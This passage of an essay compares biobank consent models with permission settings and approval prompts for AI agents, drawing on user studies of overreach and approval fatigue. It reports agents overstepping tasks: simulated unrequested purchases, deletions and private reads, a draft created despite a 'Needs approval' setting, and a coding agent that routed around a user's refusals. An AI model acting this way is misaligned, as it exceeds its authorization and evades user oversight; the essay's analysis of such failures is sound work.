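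The comparison looks better for an agent's capabilities than for its individual actions. An ethics committee approves a study, not each test that a laboratory runs on a blood sample. The nearest equivalent to a new study might be a new capability, such as letting the agent make payments or installing a model that works unsupervised for much longer. These changes happen over weeks and months, which gives outsiders time to consider whether existing users' consent covers them. If the provider adds payments to an assistant that people connected only to summarise newsletters, their consent surely doesn't cover it. Such a review would also address the part of Steinberg's problem that comes from providers changing their agents. It would not have caught the email to the colleague if sending email was already an approved capability.

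Keeping people informed would be easier for an agent's provider than for a biobank. A biobank has to find people who have moved house, while a provider can reach the user on screen and has a record of what its agent did. The note about the user's Lisbon trip could easily have mentioned the email and the terms of the fare. But telling her afterwards has limited value, because the airline would already have her money. A biobank participant who learns that researchers plan a study she objects to can often withdraw before it begins.

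Withdrawal has the same weakness, because neither kind can undo what has already happened. A biobank can destroy a sample but can't remove it from published results. This matters little to most participants, because one sample among many thousands hardly affects a study, and the study hardly affects the person who gave it. But when an agent makes a bad purchase, one person bears the whole loss within seconds. A right to withdraw that is most useful after several years offers little protection against such a loss.

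### What broad consent would still lack

The largest difference between a biobank and an agent is that the agent makes commitments in the user's name. Broad consent was designed to settle what researchers may do with things participants have handed over. It has no rule for who bears the cost when an outsider, such as a hotel, relies in good faith on an agent's promise that went beyond what the user authorized.

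The reasons for accepting less information also differ. Under broad consent, people give up some control for the sake of medical research. Wiertz and Boldt describe medical progress as a public good and the most obvious reason for relaxing the usual standard. A user who doesn't want the agent to ask about every step is mostly saving her own time. She may be entitled to make that trade for herself, perhaps more clearly than a biobank is entitled to ask strangers to give up control. But a provider that asks fewer questions to avoid putting customers off can't claim to be serving the public good.

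Providers could rebuild most of the bounded permission for agents now. They could state what the agent is for and which methods it may not use, say who will receive what, let access expire, and report the steps a user would care about. They could also adopt the American warning about unknown studies. None of this requires a new institution, and some of it is ordinary software design. The user's permission would be much more definite than the one she gave by linking an inbox in March and typing a sentence in May.

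AI agents have no established equivalent of an independent reviewer. Biobanks could use the ethics committees that medicine had already set up for other research, which had legal powers and some independence from the people whose work they judged. A provider can promise that its agent will act only within the user's instructions, but at present the provider itself usually judges whether the agent has kept to them. This matters a great deal if Steinberg is right that imperfectly informed consent depends on institutions for its validity. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* reaches a similar conclusion about medical data used to develop AI, where a patient who agrees to diabetes research may end up contributing to a commercial product for something else. It finds that no available model of consent fully reconciles complete disclosure with what is practical,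 and suggests that consent alone is not enough.

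## Can users settle an agent's permissions in advance?

Broad consent gives one permission for everything within its bounds. A user can't use it to let an agent pay for flights but not contact her colleagues, unless the provider happens to have drawn the bounds that way. A biobank donor may likewise be glad to help public cancer research but not want a company to have her blood. Some biobanks therefore split the permission into categories and let donors decide about each one. Providers of AI agents now offer similar settings.

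### Choosing by category

A tiered consent form asks several questions instead of one. According to Wiertz and Boldt, these typically cover which diseases researchers may study, whether they may share the data with other institutions, and whether the donor wants to hear about unexpected findings. A donor can agree to everything or limit her consent to a single study.

Meta-consent lets people choose how researchers should ask them. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, give people four options:

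- **Specific consent:** researchers must ask about every project.
- **Broad consent:** researchers ask only about broad categories of research.
- **Blanket consent:** researchers may do any research without asking.
- **Blanket refusal:** researchers may do none.

A person picks one option for each type of data, such as patient records, and for each type of research, such as commercial research. She can change her choices at any time, and the system should remind her regularly to review them.

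A donor who ticks "companies may use my sample" on a tiered consent form has decided to let companies use it. If she instead picks specific consent for commercial research, she has arranged for researchers to ask her later and hasn't yet agreed to any commercial study.

Ploug and Holm built a phone app for making these choices and invited a representative sample of 1,000 Danish adults to try it. The 221 who completed it answered differently for commercial and public research. For commercial research, 62% wanted researchers to ask every time and 15% would always allow it. The figures for public research were 30% and 45%. Hardly anyone refused outright, even for commercial research (4%).

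People spent a median of about 40 seconds on the screen for types of data and about 30 seconds on the one for types of research. Most said the choices were easy to understand, but Ploug and Holm didn't test whether they had understood them. Their answers are limited evidence that they did, since cancer patients' ratings of their own understanding were only weakly related to what they knew. The response rate was also low, so the figures may not hold for Danes in general.

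### Do people's choices stay the same?

Choosing in advance works only if a person's preferences stay stable, or if she notices when they change and updates her settings. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* describes a health study in South Tyrol, Italy, that lets participants revise their choices. Between 2011 and 2018, only 22 people did. The median change came 18 days after the original consent, which looks more like second thoughts than changed circumstances. Most participants may have had stable preferences, or they may have forgotten that the settings existed.

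Research changes too, so a broad consent can go out of date. In *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research*, Ploug and Holm argue that a national platform for meta-consent would solve this. It would help, but a person who chose blanket consent there would have the same problem until she acted on a reminder.

People's choices also depend on which options they see. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* describes focus groups with 15 people from a genetic study of epilepsy. They preferred having several options for sharing their data, but were more likely to agree to public release when they had fewer. One explanation is that people who want to help will accept public release if the only alternative is not sharing, but will choose a middle option if there is one.

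Agreeing on a separate form can still be a real decision. *An open access pilot freely sharing cancer genomic data* reports on 194 people in a Texas cancer biobank who received a separate form asking to make their genetic data openly available. More than half agreed. The researchers taught 37 of these people about the risks, tested their understanding, and asked them again. Most understood the risks adequately and still wanted to share their data.

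### Who decides what the options are?

Neil Manson accepts that biobanks may offer meta-consent but argues that it is burdensome and that funders have no ethical duty to pay for it. In *The biobank consent debate*, Ploug and Holm replied that Manson's account of the costs was incomplete and that meta-consent suits the way biobanks work. Manson (2020), in *The case against meta-consent*, answered that their reply had strengthened the case against it. Denmark already gives its residents an identification number and an official electronic mailbox, so a national meta-consent platform would probably cost less there than in most countries. A settings page for an AI agent costs the provider little, and most of the burden falls on the user who has to fill it in.

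Choosing the right categories is harder. Critics of tiered consent say that any list of categories reflects somebody's values. The Havasupai objected to research on their ancestors' migration, and a form that divided research by disease wouldn't have covered it. Wiertz and Boldt answer that a donor who finds no suitable category can choose to hear about every study. But that brings back the work the categories were supposed to save her and the researchers. Wiertz and Boldt also suggest letting the public help choose the categories, which would suit most people but not everyone.

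Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, question why donors should shape these choices at all. They think research is more like a flight, which passengers can choose to take but can't redirect once it is moving, than a sandwich shop, where customers choose their own fillings because they are the authority on their own lunch. Because research needs expertise and steady participation, and its purpose is to help future patients, they think researchers and their overseers should decide what choices to offer. Donors can then decide whether to take part, and can withdraw later.

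Whether or not this argument works for biobanks, it favours giving an agent's user more control. A trip to Lisbon is much more like lunch than like medical research, because the user is the authority on whom she wants to contact and how much she wants to spend, and no future patient suffers if she changes her mind. The provider knows more than she does about how agents fail, which is a reason for it to suggest and explain settings, but not to decide which parts of her own trip she may control.

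### Allow, ask or never

For an agent, the counterpart to a tiered form is a set of standing rules in which the user chooses, for each category of action, whether the agent may act freely, must ask first, or must never act. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval every time an action needed permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance.

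The settings didn't always work as their names suggested. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude once created an email draft without asking. The browser's technical record showed that the system had marked the action as not needing approval. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect Claude to ask first.

The three settings match three of Ploug and Holm's options. For a given category, "allow" is blanket consent, "ask" is specific consent and "never" is blanket refusal. Ideally, the user will allow routine actions, forbid those she would never want, and keep "ask" for the few in between.

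### What happened when users wrote the rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether permission rules that users write themselves protect them. Yan preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data, and ran it online in August 2026. The 113 people in the final sample lived in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through one simulated day of sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing plans for a trip.

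The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the task. The assistant tried to

- phone the airport to confirm the flight,
- add $12 travel insurance,
- buy a $25 lounge pass,
- permanently delete an old timesheet,
- read recent bank transactions,
- read private messages, and
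- post publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 people in this group. In the third, 35 people first wrote one standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

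| Who decided | Approval prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| AI reviewer, then user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's standing rules, then user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with the AI reviewer, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time over deciding on every action, because writing them took time. Nearly all necessary actions went ahead in every group.

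The rules let so much through because most of them only required the assistant to ask first. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and users approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

Rule writers approved 67% of the overreach they saw, while people who decided on every action approved 40% and those with the AI reviewer approved 46%. Some of the gap could come from selection. Anyone who had chosen "never" for private information, for instance, didn't see the prompts about bank transactions or private messages, so the people who did see them were probably more willing to allow them. But selection can't explain the whole gap, because even if rule writers would have denied every overreach action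 they weren't asked about, they would still have approved 54% of the total.

Yan didn't collect people's reasons, so the rest of the gap has no clear explanation. Perhaps people who had written rules felt protected by them and judged each request less strictly. The number of prompts can't fully explain the gap, because people with the AI reviewer saw about as many prompts and approved them less often.

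Yan counted an action as overreach if the original task didn't call for it, whether or not the user wanted it. Every rule writer who saw the request to phone the airport approved it, which seems sensible. A user who accepts $12 insurance when the assistant proposes it has extended the task, and she has authorized the purchase as long as she understood the request. The study therefore shows that standing rules only weakly limited what the agent did, but it doesn't show that the agent acted against users' wishes 148 times.

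Still, some approvals seem inconsistent with what participants had said minutes earlier. Before the simulation, they answered questions about eight similar actions. Rule writers were later prompted about 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said they would "never" allow, and they approved 24. About half of the rule writers approved at least one. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have given in. Either way, a preference that changes within about ten minutes is an unreliable basis for a rule meant to last for months.

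The study was also limited to a one-day simulation in which nobody's own money or messages were at stake. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, but later recruited more people for the rule-writing group only, because it was smaller. The late recruitment probably didn't create the result, because the gap between rule writers and people who decided on every action was already 25 points in the first, fully randomized sample, though that sample had just 16 rule writers.

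In a real agent, software would also have to categorize each action. Yan built a classifier that sorted 120 tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous, by their descriptions, and simulated "never" rules for each type of action. It failed to block 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Biobanks have a similar problem. *Guideline for feedback of individual genetic research findings*, which covers genetics research in Africa, warns that researchers struggle to keep track of different participants' choices under tiered consent.

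### Narrower rules

Yan's categories may have been too broad for anyone to commit to a single rule for each. "Send or publish" covered both replying to a dinner host and announcing publicly that the user was away from home. A sensible person could want the agent to send the reply but never make the announcement, and "ask" was the only rule that allowed for both preferences.

Many agents let users choose "Always Allow" for a whole tool. If a user chooses it when an agent asks to search a sales folder for a price list, the agent can later search her entire home folder without asking again. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers narrower rules, such as allowing searches of only the price list or the sales folder. ConLeash describes each action by what the agent reads, where the information goes, how sensitive it is, and what effect the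 action has. It automatically allows later actions within the same limits and prompts the user about any others.

Li and colleagues had 16 people try both kinds of permission, and 15 preferred ConLeash. Participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when that choice covered a whole tool. In a questionnaire before the study, 13 participants had said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. Choosing it more often therefore isn't good in itself, though a careless choice permits less with ConLeash.

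People could also write prohibitions in their own words, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48. It couldn't interpret vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". It also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", which would be useful for the trip to Lisbon.

This is encouraging, but the study was small, and Li and colleagues were testing their own system. They recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine of the 16 participants used AI agents every day. Yan's participants had no software background and had to make rules before seeing what the agent would do, while ConLeash users decided on a concrete action and could extend that decision to similar ones. The timing of the decision may have helped as much as its narrower scope.

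Letting the user set rules as cases come up would probably help with the trip to Lisbon too. In March, she has little idea what "allow the agent to send messages" would involve. In May, when the agent asks to email her colleague about moving a meeting, she can allow this email, allow all emails about scheduling, or refuse all emails to people at work. A rule she sets with a specific case in front of her is more likely to match what she wants.

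Narrow rules can't cover a distinction nobody thought to include. If a traveller who keeps the Sabbath limits an agent to flights under 900 euros on three named airlines, the agent could still book her a seat on Saturday.

### Is a predicted permission the user's own?

A program could also learn the user's preferences and answer for her. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether an assistant should share specific data about them in imagined tasks such as making a booking or filing taxes. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no just for now and be asked again next time. The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's answers from her earlier ones, from facts such as age and trust in AI, and from the answers of people who had chosen similarly.

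It predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly, and 94.4% on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. These figures are less impressive than they look, because people answered "always" much more often than "never". Guessing "always" every time would have been correct for 5,244 of the 7,563 test answers, or 69%.

Without a person's earlier answers to learn from, the model was right only 66.9% of the time. The full model wrongly shared about 15% of what people wanted to keep private, whereas always sharing would release all of it.

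The test also left out every answer that included "ask me next time". On average, people gave such answers for more than half of the data the tasks needed. The model therefore predicts what people want when they have already decided, and Yan's results suggest that they often haven't. The model did worst on some of the most sensitive data, with 59% accuracy for payment details.

Consent is something a person does, and even a perfect prediction of it doesn't replace it. A surgeon who knows her patient well may be certain that he would agree to an operation, but if he is awake and competent, she still has to ask him.

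The user could, however, authorize the program to decide for her. Sheehan and colleagues point out that people delegate choices all the time, such as when they ask a friend to order for them in a restaurant. To do this well, they need to know how the friend will choose, what values will guide the choice, and what the friend is trying to achieve. A user who delegates to a prediction program would therefore need to know that it relies partly on what other people chose, roughly how often it is wrong, and which kinds of data it handles badly. She would then have authorized a way of deciding and left the individual decisions to the program.

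She would also need to be able to exclude things from it. Wu and colleagues suggest letting the program act only when it is confident and leaving uncertain cases to the user. Treating its predictions only as suggestions would be safer still. If the program proposes "always share your travel dates with airlines" and she accepts, she has authorized that rule in the ordinary way.

Even then, a program that learns from users' answers would repeat their mistakes on their behalf, and they would have fewer chances to notice. Participants agreed to share data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed that a task needed it.

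### What a rule settles

An "allow" rule for a category of actions can authorize those that the user and the provider would both recognise as belonging to it. A user who takes "send messages" to mean private messages hasn't permitted public posts. Such a rule works best when the actions in the category differ little in the ways the user cares about, as with looking up travel times. A rule for spending needs a limit on the amount, and probably on what the agent may buy, because it would otherwise cover both a bus ticket and a non-refundable fare.

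A "never" rule requires less understanding from the user, since a refusal is valid even if it rests on a misunderstanding. But it may also stop the agent from doing something the user wanted. In Yan's study, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions across the whole group.

"Ask" neither permits nor forbids anything, so the user's authorization has to come later, when the agent makes its request. Waiting can be wise, because by then she can know the price of the fare or who will receive the email, which she can't know when she chooses the setting. But waiting helps only if she considers the request carefully. She may also think she has already set a limit, since "ask" looks like a cautious compromise between the other two options. Yan's participants felt in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least.

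Yan suggests that settings screens should show examples of the requests that choosing "ask" would produce and estimate how many to expect. Ploug and Holm's app already showed people estimates of how many requests their choices would bring and how much those choices would restrict research.

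## Does asking the user again at each step restore consent?

If an agent asked before every step and the user answered each request, she might seem to have given ordinary informed consent in instalments. Biobanks had a similar idea for studies they couldn't describe in advance, and some built systems for going back to participants.

### Dynamic consent

*Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes a personal website or app through which participants and researchers stay in touch for as long as the research lasts. A woman who joins a biobank might start by allowing any study of heart disease and asking to be consulted about each other study. When a researcher wants to use her sample to study dementia, she gets a message explaining the study and agrees or refuses. If she falls ill and doesn't want messages, she can pause them. She can also change an earlier answer, and the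 system should then apply the change.

Kaye and colleagues wanted to fix several problems with paper consent forms. When a new study falls outside what participants agreed to, researchers have to track them down again, which is slow and expensive. If that is impractical, researchers often ask an ethics committee to decide on the participants' behalf. A participant who objects to one study usually has to withdraw from the biobank altogether. With dynamic consent, she could refuse that study and stay in the others.

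Software would also send a participant's choices with her sample, attached to her data in a form that other institutions' computers can read, so a laboratory abroad would know what she had allowed. AI agents could do something similar. If the assistant passes the hotel search to another company's agent, it could send the user's instruction to leave her colleagues alone along with her dates and budget, though this would work only if the other company honoured the instruction.

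### What participants do with it

The CHRIS study in South Tyrol uses dynamic consent. According to *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, participants can go online or phone at any time to change their answers on data sharing, further contact, what happens to their samples if they die, and which results they want to hear. The study recruited 13,393 adults, and 22 of them, about one in 600, had changed an answer by 2018.

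More people responded when the study approached them with something new. In two smaller studies within CHRIS, 77% and 86% took part. Participants also valued being able to change their choices, which is reasonable even though hardly any did. But a biobank that waits for participants to revise their old settings will learn very little about how their wishes have changed, and asking them a specific question would probably work better.

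CHRIS doesn't ask about every study, though. Participants consent to specific rules for sharing data but to a broad range of research, which may cover heart disease, cancer, and neurological and metabolic illness. They can follow what researchers are doing through newsletters, public meetings and a website. So the longest-running example of dynamic consent is closer to broad consent with regular updates than to asking at each step, and its results can't show what would happen if people had to answer a hundred requests.

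An Australian platform for genomic research works in a similar way. *‘CTRL’* says that most people sign a paper form at an appointment, hear about the platform there, and register by themselves afterwards if they want to. This suits people who are content with the paper form. But because registration is optional, the platform's users are probably keener on making decisions than other participants. *Evaluation of CTRL*, which covers its use by people with inherited heart conditions, notes that scholars still disagree about the effects of dynamic consent and calls for more structured testing.

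### "Over and over again"

Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg made the best-known objection in 2013. As Kaye and colleagues summarise it, participants would have to consent "over and over again" to every development in the biobank, serious or trivial. This would fail to respect people who would rather help without being involved. It could also produce "consent fatigue", in which people lose interest and their consent means less.

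Kaye and colleagues reply that dynamic consent doesn't require anyone to answer every request. A participant can give broad consent, switch off the updates, and return years later if she wants more say. Sheehan and colleagues, who prefer broad consent, accept that this answers part of the objection.

The reply is weaker for people who leave the requests switched on. Sheehan and colleagues point out that a biobank can either send participants each request or leave them to check for requests themselves. If it sends them, participants may get so many that they agree without reading, refuse everything or stop replying. The result could be "a kind of broad or blanket consent by default", which dynamic consent was designed to avoid. If participants have to check, the biobank must give them enough time to do so before a study starts. An agent in the middle of a booking can't wait for weeks, so its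 requests have to interrupt the user.

*Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* states the philosophical worry that consent loses the quality that made it valid when it becomes routine. This is still largely a prediction for biobanks, because few have asked for consent often enough to test it. AI agents ask far more often, and there is now some evidence about how users respond.

### Replacing the request with a record

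A more recent proposal would still inform donors about each study but not require them to reply. Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, suggest that a donor start by giving broad consent, which she can narrow. A record then shows her each past or planned study that uses her sample, and a language model answers her questions about it. She can withdraw from a planned study or change her consent. If she never opens the record, her original consent stands.

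The record would sit on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards. (Barnes is affiliated with AminoChain, a blockchain company, as well as with Harvard Medical School.) In *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*, Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) ask why an ordinary database wouldn't do, given that donors would see the record only through the language model and couldn't check it themselves. The model may also make mistakes, and nobody has settled how many would be acceptable. Existing systems often check participants' understanding with a short quiz, and it is unclear what would replace it. Alexiou and colleagues also ask whether a donor who never looks should stay under broad consent or have to review it from time to time.

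Barnes and colleagues want the model to adapt its explanation to each donor, using simpler words or analogies where they help. In *Consent, Legal Certainty and the Need for Governance* (2025), Bartlett, Bowden and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of meta-consent, also point out that each donor would then read a different text, which makes it harder to say what they have all agreed to.

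An AI agent can already offer much of this, since it can keep a log and explain it on request. However, the explanation may come from the same model that did the work, which is a problem if the model misunderstood what it did. The list of planned uses is a more useful idea for agents because it lets a person object before anything happens. An agent can do the same by showing the user its plan.

### Thirteen per cent

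Most agents have relied on approval prompts instead. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined in April 2026. They note that one request to a coding agent, such as reorganising a program's login code, can set off dozens of prompts. Each prompt stops the work until the user answers.

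In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its coding agent would by default stop asking most subscribers to approve individual actions and would have software review the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with evidence from the largest test of how people answer approval requests.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Automated review blocked 89% of the same commands.

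Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated prompts. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start, unless Anthropic randomised when the command appeared, which its article doesn't mention.

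Fatigue within a session can't be the main explanation, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, or they may not have cared because the test environment held none of their own files. For both reasons, 13.6% is probably a poor estimate of how often developers would stop a command that was about to wipe their own work. Still, the true figure is unlikely to be nearly high enough for each click to count as an informed decision.

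Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion, though less clearly than the company suggests. Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts, which would be right if 97% of the commands were harmless, and most of them probably are. Stronger evidence is that 62% of users have at some time turned off the prompts or told the agent to stop asking before it runs commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. These users have done roughly what a biobank participant does when she switches to broad consent, as Kaye and colleagues would allow. But broad consent comes with stated limits and an ethics committee, and a user who turns off the prompts may have neither.

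### What developers say about their own approvals

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that carelessness explains why people approve agents' actions without close review. They surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, asking how carefully they reviewed the code an agent wrote and how often they approved its actions without close review. The survey covered seven types of action, such as reading secret files, going online and running destructive commands.

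Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures include developers who approve web searches without looking closely but read every deletion, which may be sensible. But 21% often approved the reading of secrets or other sensitive files without looking closely, and this was the lowest figure for any of the seven types.

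Code review may get more care because developers expect to answer for code that stays in the project, where colleagues read it and it can fail months later. An action often leaves no trace in the finished program. For example, a command can copy a password to another computer without changing the code. Developers who compared the changed lines of code with the old ones were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action without close review, so the habit of checking something concrete may carry over to approving actions. The survey can't show which habit influences the other.

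Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no incident or concern. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. A provider therefore can't expect to restore attention simply by warning people that agents sometimes do harm.

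These are people's own accounts of what they do, and such accounts may leave things out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did. Almost half of the interviewees, answering in their own words, described partial understanding or none. The two groups were mostly different people and answered in different ways, so the gap doesn't prove that the survey respondents were overconfident. But the interviews suggest what a survey answer of "full" understanding may leave out. One interviewee understood only the output and "observable things", and another couldn't tell what the agent's helper agents were doing or what instructions they had.

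Their accounts of the prompts were less confident. About 48% of those who answered questions about permissions said they read the requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and read nothing. That person's problem was more a lack of time than fatigue with prompts, so a better-designed prompt might not have helped.

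Salerno and colleagues conclude that a long run of approvals may mean only that the user was in a hurry. If a system learns permissions from past behaviour, its provider shouldn't assume that a user who has clicked "allow" forty times wants the agent to stop asking.

### Why Yan's participants did better

The people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, so they seem to have done far better than Anthropic's professional testers. The two studies measured different things, since buying a lounge pass nobody asked for is not like running a destructive command. But several differences between the studies could help explain the gap.

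Yan's prompts described each action in everyday words and gave the amount, the recipient or the data involved. Participants saw the technical name only if they clicked for more information. Most people can judge at a glance whether an assistant should spend $25 on a lounge pass. Coding agents usually show the command itself, but users may learn little from it about what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py. The prompt looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

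Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the user couldn't tell from the prompt what she was approving (a few reports involved both). Public reports are a skewed sample because nobody files one when a prompt works. But they show that uninformative prompts can lead to real losses, and Zhong and colleagues argue that such prompts also drive people to switch approval off.

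Yan's participants also had shorter sessions. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt, and none came close to the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst. The shorter sessions can explain only part of the gap, since Anthropic's testers did badly from the start.

Approval depended heavily on the kind of action. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. About a third approved each of the other five overreach actions, which involved spending money, deleting a file or reading something private. Excluding the phone call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. People were fairly good at refusing actions with an obvious downside, but they mostly accepted what looked like harmless help.

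People may also refuse overreach more readily when it is common. Seven of Yan's 18 requests were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. But frequency can't be the full explanation, because overreach made up most of the requests seen by people in Yan's study who had an AI reviewer, and they approved slightly more of it. Yan's questions before the simulation must also have made people think about permission.

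Yan didn't vary these things separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The plain descriptions and the familiar actions seem the most important. Anthropic calls its commands clearly dangerous, and professional testers could presumably have recognised the danger if they had looked. But people can understand a sentence about spending $25 at a glance, whereas a command takes a moment to work out, and people in a hurry don't take that moment.

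### Plans get more scrutiny than actions

Claude Code can also propose a plan before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions.

The figure shows that people often disagree with plans and say so, which they hardly ever do with individual actions. But a rejected plan doesn't mean that the user caught something dangerous. She may have wanted a different approach or noticed that her own request was unclear. Plans may also contain more mistakes than single commands do. The figure also doesn't measure how many bad plans users approve.

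Users can probably judge a plan better than they can judge each step separately. A plan usually arrives soon after the user makes her request, when she still has her goal in mind, and it describes in ordinary language where the agent's steps are meant to lead. When the agent instead asks to change one file, the change may be harmless in itself but part of a plan she would never have accepted, and she can't see that from the agent's question.

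Developers also seem to care more about the agent's direction than about individual commands. When Wu and colleagues asked why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone the wrong way, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan gives developers a chance to catch a misunderstanding or wrong approach before the agent starts work.

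A plan can't include what the agent hasn't yet found out. For the Lisbon trip, the agent might propose to look up the date of the wedding, ask the user's colleague to move the Friday meeting, and book the cheapest flight and the recommended hotel. The user would very likely notice the request to her colleague. But she wouldn't learn the airline's refund rules, because the agent wouldn't have visited the airline's website yet. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred confirming some steps along the way to confirming everything at the end. People seem to want to see the agent's general direction early and to confirm a few steps later.

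### When a repeated request yields a real decision

One way to tell whether users are deciding or approving by reflex is to check whether their answers depend on what the agent asks to do. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action let 94% of the necessary actions go ahead but only 40% of the ones that overreached. Claude Code users approve 97% of all prompts, and Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, or about 95% after 50 prompts. The comparison is rough because the 97% and the 95% come from different groups, but if it is even approximately right, we can learn almost nothing about an action from the fact that someone approved it late in a long session.

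Clicking "allow" without taking in the request is doubtful as consent even on Millum and Bromwich's undemanding account, because the user doesn't know what she is permitting. A provider could answer that she had the chance to read the request, and Dougherty does hold people to terms they accept by ticking a box without reading, provided the terms are of reasonable length. One prompt is surely short enough, but a hundred in an afternoon may not be. A provider that has measured how few people notice a dangerous prompt can also hardly claim to believe that they were all paying attention. By Dougherty's principle, it can't rely on consent it knows results from serious ignorance.

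Some users deliberately approve prompts without reading them because they have decided to let the agent proceed. That decision is a single broad permission, and the later clicks add nothing to it. A provider shouldn't treat one of those clicks as specific consent to wiping a disk.

Asking again can restore what the earlier permission lacked, but only if the user takes the request in, which is much more likely when requests are few. The agent shouldn't ask about steps that any sensible user would take for granted, such as searching for flights. Steps that are easy to undo may not need a request either. Yan suggests a short countdown for these, during which the user can cancel the action before it runs. The agent would then ask only about actions that are costly or hard to reverse and those that may go beyond the task. People already report checking some of these requests more carefully. In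 a study by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they did so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% for unexpected requests.

The request also has to describe the effect, as in "Delete 212 photos, with no way to get them back?" If the agent only asks "Run this script?", the user has to work out the consequences herself. An agent can't always describe the effect truthfully, since a command can do things that nobody foresaw. In those cases the agent should say so, and the user will at least know that she is taking a risk.

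The agent also has to respect the user's refusals. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, after which it stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route stayed within the limit. Users often want an agent to find another way. A user who won't let it read a file of passwords may be happy for it to finish the job without them, or she may mean that it should do nothing that requires a password. A prompt that offers only "allow" and "deny" doesn't let her say which she means.

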